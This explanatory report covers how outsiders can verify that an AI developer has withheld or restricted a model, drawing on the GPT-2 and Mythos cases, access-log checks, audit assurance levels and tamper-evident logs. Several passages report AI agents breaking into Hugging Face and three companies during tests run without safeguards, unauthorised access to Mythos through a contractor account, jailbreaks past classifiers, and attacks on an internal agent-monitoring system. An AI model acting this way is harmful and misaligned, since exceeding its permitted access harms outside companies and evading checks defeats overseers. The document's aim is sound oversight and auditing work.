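# Verifying That an AI Developer Has Withheld or Restricted a Model

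## What does it mean to withhold or restrict a model?

AI developers have at times announced that they would keep a trained model to themselves, share it with a short list of customers, or limit what their own employees may do with it. They usually do this for safety, because the model might help someone break into computer networks or design a pathogen. Outsiders cannot inspect the computers involved, so they mostly have to take the developer's word for it. Verification means giving an outside party (the *verifier*, who might be an auditor, a regulator or another state) enough evidence to tell whether the announcement is true.

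### What there is to withhold

A trained model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, that determine what the model produces for any input. During *training*, the developer's computers process huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting the weights bit by bit until the model predicts the data well. Running the finished model to get an output is called *inference*. Training a leading model uses a large data centre for weeks or months, while answering a single question needs far less hardware. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot recall that copy.

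The leading American developers therefore mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights. A customer's program sends a request through an API, a paid connection to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. The developer can record each request, refuse some of them, and cut a customer off.

A *withheld model* is a trained model that its developer says it has not made available outside the company. The developer may still use it constantly, for example to write code or do research, which is called *internal deployment*. A *restricted model* is one that its developer says only a defined group may use, or may use only for defined purposes. Both definitions refer to what the developer says because the purpose of verification is to find out whether the claim is true.

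### Six claims and what would refute them

Developers' statements run from very weak to very strong.

| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The model is not public | Anyone can download the weights or sign up for access |
| Only named customers use it | One user who is not on the list, such as an intruder or a buyer of resold access |
| Customers use it only for certain purposes | An approved customer puts it to a forbidden use |
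| Only certain staff use it | An outsider runs it, or an employee from the wrong team |
| Nobody runs it | A single inference anywhere, including an automated test |
| The weights no longer exist | One surviving copy, for instance in a backup |

The order is rough, because a limit on purposes can be added to any limit on people, and even fully public models have limits on purposes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who submits input to the company's products, including customers who come through cloud companies and authorised resellers. A team at Anthropic monitors use and can warn, slow down or cut off a customer it suspects of breaking the policy. An outsider can easily confirm that such a policy exists, but cannot see the content of customers' requests, which would show whether they obey it.

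Developers tend to phrase claims about withholding or restricting a model as rules about who may use it, but people can break those rules. If a stranger gets in through a contractor's account, "only our partners are allowed to use it" is still true, but "only our partners use it" is false, and the company may not know. A verifier has to decide which claim to test, because a copy of the contract is decent evidence that only partners are allowed to use the model but almost no evidence that only partners do.

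Limits on staff access can be hard to enforce. A US export order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To block only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of the person behind each request. Tom's Hardware reported that the company did not try to filter users this way and instead disabled both models for everyone.

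The last two claims in the table allow no exceptions. A company that has shelved a model may still run it in an automatic nightly test, so the parties need to agree beforehand whether a test counts as use. Deletion is even harder to verify, because copying a file leaves no mark on the original.

### GPT-2, 2019

The best-known early case, GPT-2, shows how quickly a claim can move between these categories. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was not releasing the model because of "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It published a much smaller version and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.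 MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

By May the full model was no longer strictly withheld, because OpenAI was sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research. It had also moved to what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time. In August it published a version about half the size of the full one. OpenAI named four institutions then analysing the unreleased model: Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. In November OpenAI published the full model's weights, along with code, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

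Within nine months the same GPT-2 weights went from private to restricted to public, and at each stage outsiders relied on OpenAI's account of who had them. Keeping the weights secret also became less important as other groups replicated the model. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five such groups. It found these conversations awkward because they touched on proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. A verifier who correctly certified that summer that GPT-2's weights were secure would therefore have told the public little about who could generate fake text.

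### The Mythos models, 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models are the main current example, and a more elaborate one. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered it for defensive work to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The announcement limited both customers and purposes, but it did not name the other organisations.

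Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the list. By June, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) put the total at roughly 200, including the US government.

That month Anthropic also changed what it restricted. It released Mythos 5 to the approved group and Fable 5 to everyone, describing Fable 5 as the same underlying model with safeguards added. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened Fable's traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed those requests to an older, weaker model. More than 95% of sessions never triggered this fallback.

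The arrangement continues in the current versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), released on 9 November, Fable is available to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The company checks applicants through two verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

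### A breach on the first day

The restriction on Mythos Preview failed on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few people in a private online forum, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, had been using the model since 7 April. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, the group used that person's access and guessed where the model was located, helped by details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The members had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, and they still had access when the story came out.

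The public learned of this from a Bloomberg source who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the evidence as a set of screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor. That phrasing suggests, but does not prove, that the company had not detected the intruders itself. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings.

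A more serious allegation, that a China-linked group accessed Mythos, has much less evidence behind it. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the White House suspected this. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear how officials had reached that suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, reasoned that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had, but this is a guess. He made a better point that a list of 40 companies probably meant thousands of people with access, each a possible source of a leak.

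### Where the categories blur

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "the model" is. Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, so Anthropic's claim must be that the public has no access to the Mythos model *without the safeguards*. A trick that gets past the classifiers (a "jailbreak") would give a Fable user some of what Mythos customers have, without changing any customer list. A company could also truthfully say that it has switched off model A while serving the same weights under the name model B.

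Model versions cause similar confusion. When the June export order shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, some early testers kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Constantin reported that Dragos, an industrial security firm, and Cisco were among them, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. Anyone asking whether Mythos was off that week therefore had to specify the version.

A *derivative model* is fine-tuned from another model (trained a little further for a new purpose) or trained on its outputs, and it carries over some of that model's abilities. Training on outputs, called distillation, requires many of the model's answers but no copy of its weights. Anthropic said it added one of Fable's classifiers because a competitor could distil near-frontier abilities and release them without safeguards. If that happened, the original model would still be secured, and the developer's claim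 about it would still be true. Whether a promise to withhold a model also covers the developer's own derivatives depends on the promise, and developers seldom say.

Users can reach a model through companies other than its developer, which makes it harder to establish who has access. Glasswing participants could use Mythos Preview directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the records of who used it may be held by four companies. A model can also be built into a product. Anthropic notes that its Claude Security product now runs on Mythos 5.2, so anyone counting Mythos users has to include that product's customers or explain why they are left out. Unofficial resellers make users harder still to identify. Tom's Hardware described a grey market in China that resells access to Claude models through proxy servers, so the person using the model is not the account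 holder. The buyer may not be getting Claude either. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center audited 17 such services and found widespread substitution of other models. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with nearly 84% for Google's own service.

Theft of the weights is the worst of these cases. The forum users in April reportedly used Mythos on systems where it was already running, and a developer can cut off that kind of access once it learns of it. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on other hardware indefinitely without appearing in the developer's logs, and the developer's statement that it had given the model to nobody would still be true.

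### Use inside the company

A developer may use a model heavily while withholding it from the public, and a statement about customer access does not cover that internal use. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for weeks before announcing it and found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Its engineers also used Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to help with large software migrations before the models were released.

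The safeguards on a public model do not necessarily apply to models used inside the company. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the AI policy think tank GovAI, raised this at a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026. Chan said that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that the evaluations companies publish may not reflect how they have actually used a model. He thought missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but did not link this remark to a particular one.

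Gioino also reported narrower but firmer admissions from the companies themselves. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation for which OpenAI had left safeguards "intentionally not enabled". Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies, also during testing, and Anthropic acknowledged that the tests lacked the monitoring it applies to public versions. These incidents do not establish how either company runs its everyday coding work. But they show that internal runs harmed outside companies, and no limit on customers would have prevented that harm.

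### Who needs to know

Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it, because the claim implies that the model is very good. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The public therefore has an interest in knowing whether a restriction protects people or only promotes the product.

Approved customers paid for a head start on attackers, or at least rearranged their work around one. A bank that uses Mythos to find security holes in its software gains time only if attackers don't have the same tool, so it cares about leaks from every other approved organisation.

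Rivals need to know whether their own restraint makes sense. In 2019, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI in adopting staged release. This coordination is hard to keep up if a competitor can announce that it has shelved a model and quietly use it to speed up its research.

Governments now treat the customer list as a security matter. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. O'Brien (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI had not named any of them. Officials in Washington could at least compare the approved list with what OpenAI told them about use, but other governments had no list to compare.

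## Why is it hard to prove that a model has not been used?

One good record can prove that something happened. In April 2026, for example, screenshots and a live demonstration were enough to show that outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview. But to prove that nobody else had, the developer would have to produce all the records, along with some reason to believe that none are missing. The property that the records shown to a verifier leave nothing out is called *completeness*.

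Nearly every claim to have withheld or restricted a model depends on showing that certain uses never happened. For example, "Only our partners use this model" means that no one outside those partners has ever run it. One session by an outsider would refute the claim, and even a log of a million sessions by genuine partners cannot prove it, because the log may be missing an outsider's session.

Sampling solves only part of this problem. Suppose one session in 10,000 came from somebody who was not on the list. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would miss every such session about 37% of the time, and a sample of 30,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time, which is good enough for many purposes. But no sample of the log, however large, can include a session that was never logged, and a developer trying to hide unauthorized use would keep those sessions out of the log.

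### A gap that nobody intended

Records can also be incomplete when everyone is honest. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models, which it had found by searching its own test records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent it used for the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered these in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

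The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The mistake was in deciding where to look, so checking the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have helped. It was discovered because Anthropic was preparing records for an outsider, which is a reason to have outside checks even when nobody suspects a lie. The wider search makes a fifth incident much less likely, but it covered only transcripts that Anthropic had kept and chosen to include.

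### The burden of proof

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims. The report is about treaties between states, but the argument also applies to a company facing an auditor. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as the established way to prove that it has a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. To prove that it lacks the capability, it may have to provide a large amount of varied evidence. Similarly, a government can document what one research team did all year, but will struggle to show that no other team is doing the forbidden work elsewhere.

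In practice, inspectors deal with this in three ways. First, they start from declarations, as in nuclear safeguards, where the inspected party lists its sites, equipment and activities. This replaces a vague denial with a limited number of statements that inspectors can check. Second, they search for omissions and contradictions in the list, partly because the risk of discovery discourages cheating. Third, they measure a resource that the inspected party has in limited supply. AI models need computing hardware, so if declared work accounts for most of a developer's hardware, little is left for undeclared work.

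Only the measuring approach puts a limit on activities that nobody has declared or noticed, and it works only if the total is right. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret chip production would make a tally of known chips misleading. They reply that money and skilled people used for known production are not available for secret production, so a verifier can still estimate roughly how much might be missing. A company is unlikely to make its own chips in secret, but it could rent some through a subsidiary or a friendly cloud provider. Knowing that a chip is busy also does not show what it is doing. It is very difficult to tell one kind of AI work from another, even with a lot of data about hardware use and even when nobody is trying to disguise the work.

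Some statements cannot be verified. Harack and colleagues set aside agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions, because these have no observable consequences. "We have no plans to release this model" is one such statement. An outsider can check little more than whether the company has released the model so far.

They judged that states could not yet verify an agreement to regulate the computations in each other's data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort.

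### What the evidence gives away

A developer could make its denial more believable by showing the verifier everything, but doing so would give away its secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspectors who visit a military base to examine nuclear weapons may also learn where the base is vulnerable. Similarly, confirming that every AI chip is in its declared location would help verify an agreement about chips, but armed forces that depend on those chips will not want a rival to know their locations.

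The usage records of a model like Mythos are dangerous because a full log of customers' requests and the model's answers would probably describe security holes that nobody has fixed yet. A verifier who read the log to check who was using the model could also learn how to break into some customers' systems.

The tradeoff between verification and confidentiality is worse when the information is more sensitive, when the check reveals more than whether the developer complied, and when the verifier could not have learned the information another way. A test that revealed only whether the developer had complied might involve no tradeoff. This explains much of the interest in cryptographic methods, which aim to prove a fact about data without revealing the data.

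Companies also keep information secret because of competition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". But a verifier needs compute information to work out how much hardware is unaccounted for. Anthropic's answer is to show such material to outside evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions.

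The main trial of this arrangement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers catch up.

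The access did let METR disagree with Anthropic on an important point. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's risk report and much other internal data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

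Readers of these reports have to trust METR's judgement where they previously had to trust Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is competent and independent, but a rival company or a foreign government might not accept it. The terms of redaction matter too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards, interviewed in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, was still wary and expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". As a partial remedy, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators state whether the missing material affects their conclusions. METR had the right to do this at Anthropic and did so.

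### Error, carelessness and deception

The amount of evidence a verifier needs depends on what they are worried about. Suppose an auditor finds that an organisation missing from the published customer list has been using a restricted model. Someone may have left its name off by accident. The sales department may have stopped updating the list months ago, and nobody checked. Or managers may have left the name off to hide the sale.

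Accidents and careless lapses don't depend on where the auditor will look, so a random sample or a pointed question has a fair chance of finding them. In 2025, for example, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on. Such a request can expose a mistake, because an employee has to find out the answer. A dishonest company would tick the boxes anyway, although a written lie could be useful evidence against it later.

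Someone who means to deceive inspectors will study the inspection and hide things where they don't look. Harack and colleagues therefore plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that follows the rules only where it might be caught breaking them. Defending against such a party costs much more and exposes more secrets, so doing it for every claim would be wasteful. But an auditor who has looked only for mistakes should say so, or readers will assume that a clean result rules out fraud.

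### Four levels of assurance

An *assurance level* indicates how confident an auditor is and how much deception the audit could have detected. Accountants already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance when they report on a company's figures. In January 2026 a group of researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes them as increasingly rigorous, with AAL-2 and above requiring deep access for months at least.

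| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

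The researchers called their cost figures loose and highly uncertain. Their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. As of January, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one AI system through an API, with its safety filters on and off, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. The auditor would typically conclude something like "a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." The auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. An audit like this cannot detect undisclosed systems, undisclosed training runs, gaps between the documents and what staff do, or deliberate concealment.

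A recent evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 comes close to this level. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and ran five sets of tasks, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

At **AAL-2**, auditors have partial access to the internals of several systems and receive samples of logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and notes of important decisions. They repeat some of the company's tests and interview staff in several departments. They also compare statistical signatures of the models' outputs to confirm that customers get the model the auditors tested. They might conclude that they reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company followed its release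 procedure for a particular model. This is enough to catch negligence and cherry-picked results. But the auditors assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively lying, so they would miss a "shadow" system or a long-running cover-up.

A developer could therefore pass an audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 while running a supposedly withheld model on machines the auditor did not know about. It could do so without lying about the systems the auditor did examine. Developers keep many versions of their models, including research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for one customer, and weights installed in a customer's own data centre. The proposal uses the term "portfolio blindness" for a common mistake in which the auditor examines the best-known system, reports on it accurately, and leaves readers with the impression that the findings apply to the whole company.

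At **AAL-3**, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it. Several auditors work there for years, with full access to the models, continuous monitoring and the authority to examine any system or decision. Someone other than the company pays them. They could report that they see all major training runs and deployments, and that compute accounting shows no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. They could still miss sophisticated deception, for instance if the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment or several parties had colluded.

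Running a finished model for a few dozen people takes a tiny fraction of the hardware that trained it. An agreed size threshold that is low enough to detect secret training may therefore be far too high to detect secret use of a withheld model.

**AAL-4** is for parties who assume that the other side will exploit every opportunity to cheat, such as the United States and China checking each other's compliance with an agreement. It adds hardware that reports what it has run, logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections, independent teams that share no tools or staff, and rewards for insiders who disclose hidden computing. Inspectors would also take some chips apart to look for modifications. They might conclude that the hardware reports and logs confirm compliance with agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Of the four levels, only AAL-4 aims to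 detect fairly small hidden inference jobs. It could still miss a new method of evasion or an unknown weakness in the cryptography.

### Have the dates held?

AAL-2 was due by the middle of 2026, and the audits of that period were useful but short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues describe two visits to developers' premises. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model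 involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic comes much closer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. The length and access resemble AAL-2, but METR was measuring the pace of research, not auditing safety practices or checking who uses the company's models. Part of AAL-2 has arguably been achieved at one company, a few months late. Miles Brundage's institute AVERI, which promotes audits of leading AI developers, plans its own pilots. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described their goal as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

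AAL-3 now looks unlikely to be reached by early 2027. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, and Amodei has committed the company to a continuing arrangement. But AAL-3 requires several auditors who can look at anything, and a reliable account of all the company's computing. Krywko also reported in September that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit. Finding qualified auditors may be just as hard. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team.

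The date for AAL-4 depends on equipment as well as people. Harack and colleagues estimated that serious work on verification infrastructure would have to start at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before anyone could use it at full scale. A late 2027 date is therefore possible only if that work is already well under way.

### Taking a claim apart

Someone has to state a claim precisely before anyone can audit it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complained that AI companies do not make structured, standard claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. A claim about who has used a model is easier to make precise, because it concerns events that either happened or did not.

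Take a developer that has 100,000 AI chips and says that *model X* is open only to 40 named organisations and one internal team. Here X means one particular set of weights, and any derivative model would need a claim of its own. The developer's sentence contains five separate claims:

1. **Outside users:** everyone outside the company who uses X belongs to one of the 40 organisations.
2. **Other products:** no other product runs X, either under a different name or as a hidden component.
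3. **Undeclared machines:** X runs only on machines that the developer has declared.
4. **Copies:** no copy of the weights exists anywhere else.
5. **Internal use:** inside the company, only the named team uses X.

Any one of these can be false while the rest are true. For example, the customer list might be accurate while a popular chatbot secretly sends its hardest questions to X.

An AAL-2 audit could make a reasonable start on checking the outside users and the internal team by sampling logs, and could test known products to see whether they run X. Undeclared machines are harder to check. Suppose the developer can account for 99% of its computing time, and a working copy of X needs 16 chips. The remaining 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips running around the clock, enough for about 60 copies. Maintenance and idle machines might explain the missing time, but a verifier would need more evidence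 to know.

Copies of the model are the hardest problem, because auditors could account for every second of work on all 100,000 chips and still miss a stolen copy in another country. Even AAL-4 relies mainly on good security and informants to deal with theft.

The whole claim can be no more certain than its least certain part. If a verifier is 70% sure that nobody has stolen a copy, she cannot be more than 70% sure that X is restricted as the developer says, however good the customer logs are. Small doubts about each part also add up. If she is 95% sure of each of the five parts, and has no reason to think that they are connected, she should be only about 77% sure of the whole claim.

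## Can access logs show who has used a model?

The customer list is the easiest part of such a claim to check, because a provider that charges for each request has to record who sent it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service record, and rated both usage counting and customer identification as ready to use. But these ratings hold only if the provider cooperates. Ansari found no method adequate against a well-resourced provider that wanted to deceive, such as a state.

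### One request, four sets of records

Suppose an engineer at an approved bank sends Mythos some code to check for flaws. Her program attaches an API key, a long secret string that the provider issued to the bank. The request typically passes through four systems, though the details differ between companies.

An identity check looks up the key and records which account it belongs to, the time, and usually the network address the request came from. A gateway then checks whether that account may use the model, forwards the request to a suitable server, and records which model the customer asked for and where the request went. The model server runs the model and counts the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It can also record which weights produced the answer. The billing system multiplies the token counts by a price and adds the result to the bank's invoice.

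The model that handles a request may not be the one the customer asked for. For example, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that when Fable 5's safeguards intervened, the older Claude Opus 4.8 produced the response instead. An auditor therefore needs the model server's records as well as the gateway's.

Developers generally keep prompts and answers only briefly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day period for Mythos-class models, after which the company deletes the text unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires a copy. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and some approved customers can have their prompts and answers excluded from them. It treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as a separate category. An auditor who visits once a year may therefore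 be able to find out who used a model eleven months earlier, but probably not what they asked it.

### What an auditor would compare

The company writes all of these records itself, so an auditor learns more by checking them against each other than by reading any one alone.

| Records | Compared with | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved organisations | API keys that can reach the model | An outsider has a key, or a former customer's key still works |
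| API keys | Requests that the model servers handled | Some requests came in another way, such as through an internal tool |
| Tokens that the servers counted | Tokens on invoices, plus declared free and internal use | Somebody used the model without being billed or declared |
| List of products | Settings that decide which model answers each product | A product runs the model under another name |

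Comparing access logs with invoices can reveal unbilled use. Mythos 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens, so a customer who paid $50,000 for output should have received a billion tokens. If the servers recorded 1.2 billion for that customer's keys, the company has to explain the other 200 million. There may be an innocent reason, such as a free trial.

Each version of a model needs its own approved list, because an organisation might have permission to use one version but not another. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows three versions of Mythos (5, 5.1 and 5.2) that only approved partners can use.

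Auditors need a full history of the settings that match products to models, because engineers change them often and sometimes get them wrong. InfoQ (2025) reported that a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour. An auditor who looked only at the settings on the day of a visit could miss such an error. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend automatic monitoring of settings, and findings that expire when the facts behind them change.

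No company or auditor appears to have published an audit of a restricted model's access logs. The closest public evidence is general security certification. Anthropic, for example, has a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside accounting firm examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The report is some evidence that Anthropic manages access competently, but such a report does not list who used Mythos.

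### How many records to read

A computer can compare every logged request with the customer list, so this check needs no sampling. Sampling is useful for slower work, such as asking a customer whether its employee sent a request, or reading a prompt to judge whether its purpose was allowed.

If a share *p* of the records are violations, a random sample of *n* records includes at least one violation with probability

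1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a fraction *p* of records are violations, the probability that a random sample of *n* records contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% chance of finding at least one violation therefore takes a sample of about 3/*p* records. That is about 3,000 records if 0.1% are violations, and about 3 million if one in a million is.

The total amount of traffic hardly matters, so 3,000 records are as informative about 10 billion requests as about 10 million. But the formula assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that catches only 1% of those. The test then catches cheating in 0.1% of all requests, so the auditor again needs to sample about 3,000. If reviewers of an access log recognise only half of the improper requests, they must read twice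 as many records.

If an auditor checks a sample of 3,000 requests and finds none improper, that supports the claim that fewer than one request in 1,000 was improper. If customers send 100 million requests a month, up to 100,000 could still be improper. Requests from a handful of intruders, like the group that reached Mythos in April, would probably make up a much smaller share than one in 1,000. The auditor would do better to check accounts, because there were only about 200 approved organisations in June, few enough to examine them all.

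None of this arithmetic covers requests that the company never logged, which an auditor would miss even by reading the entire log.

### Making a log hard to edit

A company might also log a request and then delete the entry before an auditor arrives. A *tamper-evident* log makes this detectable. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) defines such logs as records built so that later changes, deletions or gaps show up. It also cites advice that the system should write each record when the event happens rather than reconstruct it afterwards.

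These logs use a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string, its hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and it should be infeasible to find two files with the same one. A tamper-evident log can use hashes in three steps:

1. The system hashes each new record together with the previous record's hash. In this *hash chain*, changing an old record changes every later hash.
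2. Recomputing a long chain is slow, so the system can also arrange records in a *Merkle tree*. It hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single *root hash* is left.
3. The company publishes the root hash somewhere it cannot withdraw it.

The Merkle tree lets an auditor check a single record quickly. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* gives an example with seven records. To prove that the fourth is in the log, the company supplies three hashes: one for the third record, one covering the first two, and one covering the last three. The auditor combines these with the hash of the fourth record and checks that the result equals the published root. For a log of a billion records, the proof would need only about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's records.

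The researchers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked out a scheme like this in 1991, and a company called Surety has used their ideas since 1995. Publishing a hash can be as simple as printing it in a newspaper, because nobody can go back and change every copy. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber with one of Surety's hashes printed in the New York Times.

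Suppose Anthropic had published a root hash of its access log every evening in April 2026. If the company had deleted the intruders' 7 April requests after Bloomberg's story appeared on 21 April, the log would no longer have matched the published hashes. But the hashes would not have exposed requests that were never logged, or entries that were false when recorded, such as one with the wrong customer's name.

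Anthropic keeps what it calls a tamper-proof log of every time its reviewers open customers' stored conversations. This log is useful for privacy, but it doesn't record when staff run the model.

### Certificate Transparency

The best working example of a public tamper-evident log is *Certificate Transparency*, a system of logs used in web security. A website, such as a bank's, proves its identity to visitors with a digital certificate issued by a company or agency called a certification authority. *Certificate Transparency* grew out of a 2011 attack in which hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

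Authorities submit new certificates to the logs and receive signed timestamps. Website owners can then watch the logs for certificates they never requested, and the hashes stop people editing the entries. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome requires logging for all certificates dated after 30 April 2018, and recent versions of Firefox have a similar rule. The logs are close to complete because these browsers reject unlogged certificates, which gives authorities a strong reason to log everything.

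A similar rule for AI models would be harder to enforce. Customers' software could reject any answer that arrived without a receipt from a public log. But while browser users want protection from false certificates, someone secretly using a withheld model wants the answer and will accept it without a receipt. The check would have to run on the provider's side, and the provider could switch it off unless something such as secure hardware prevented this.

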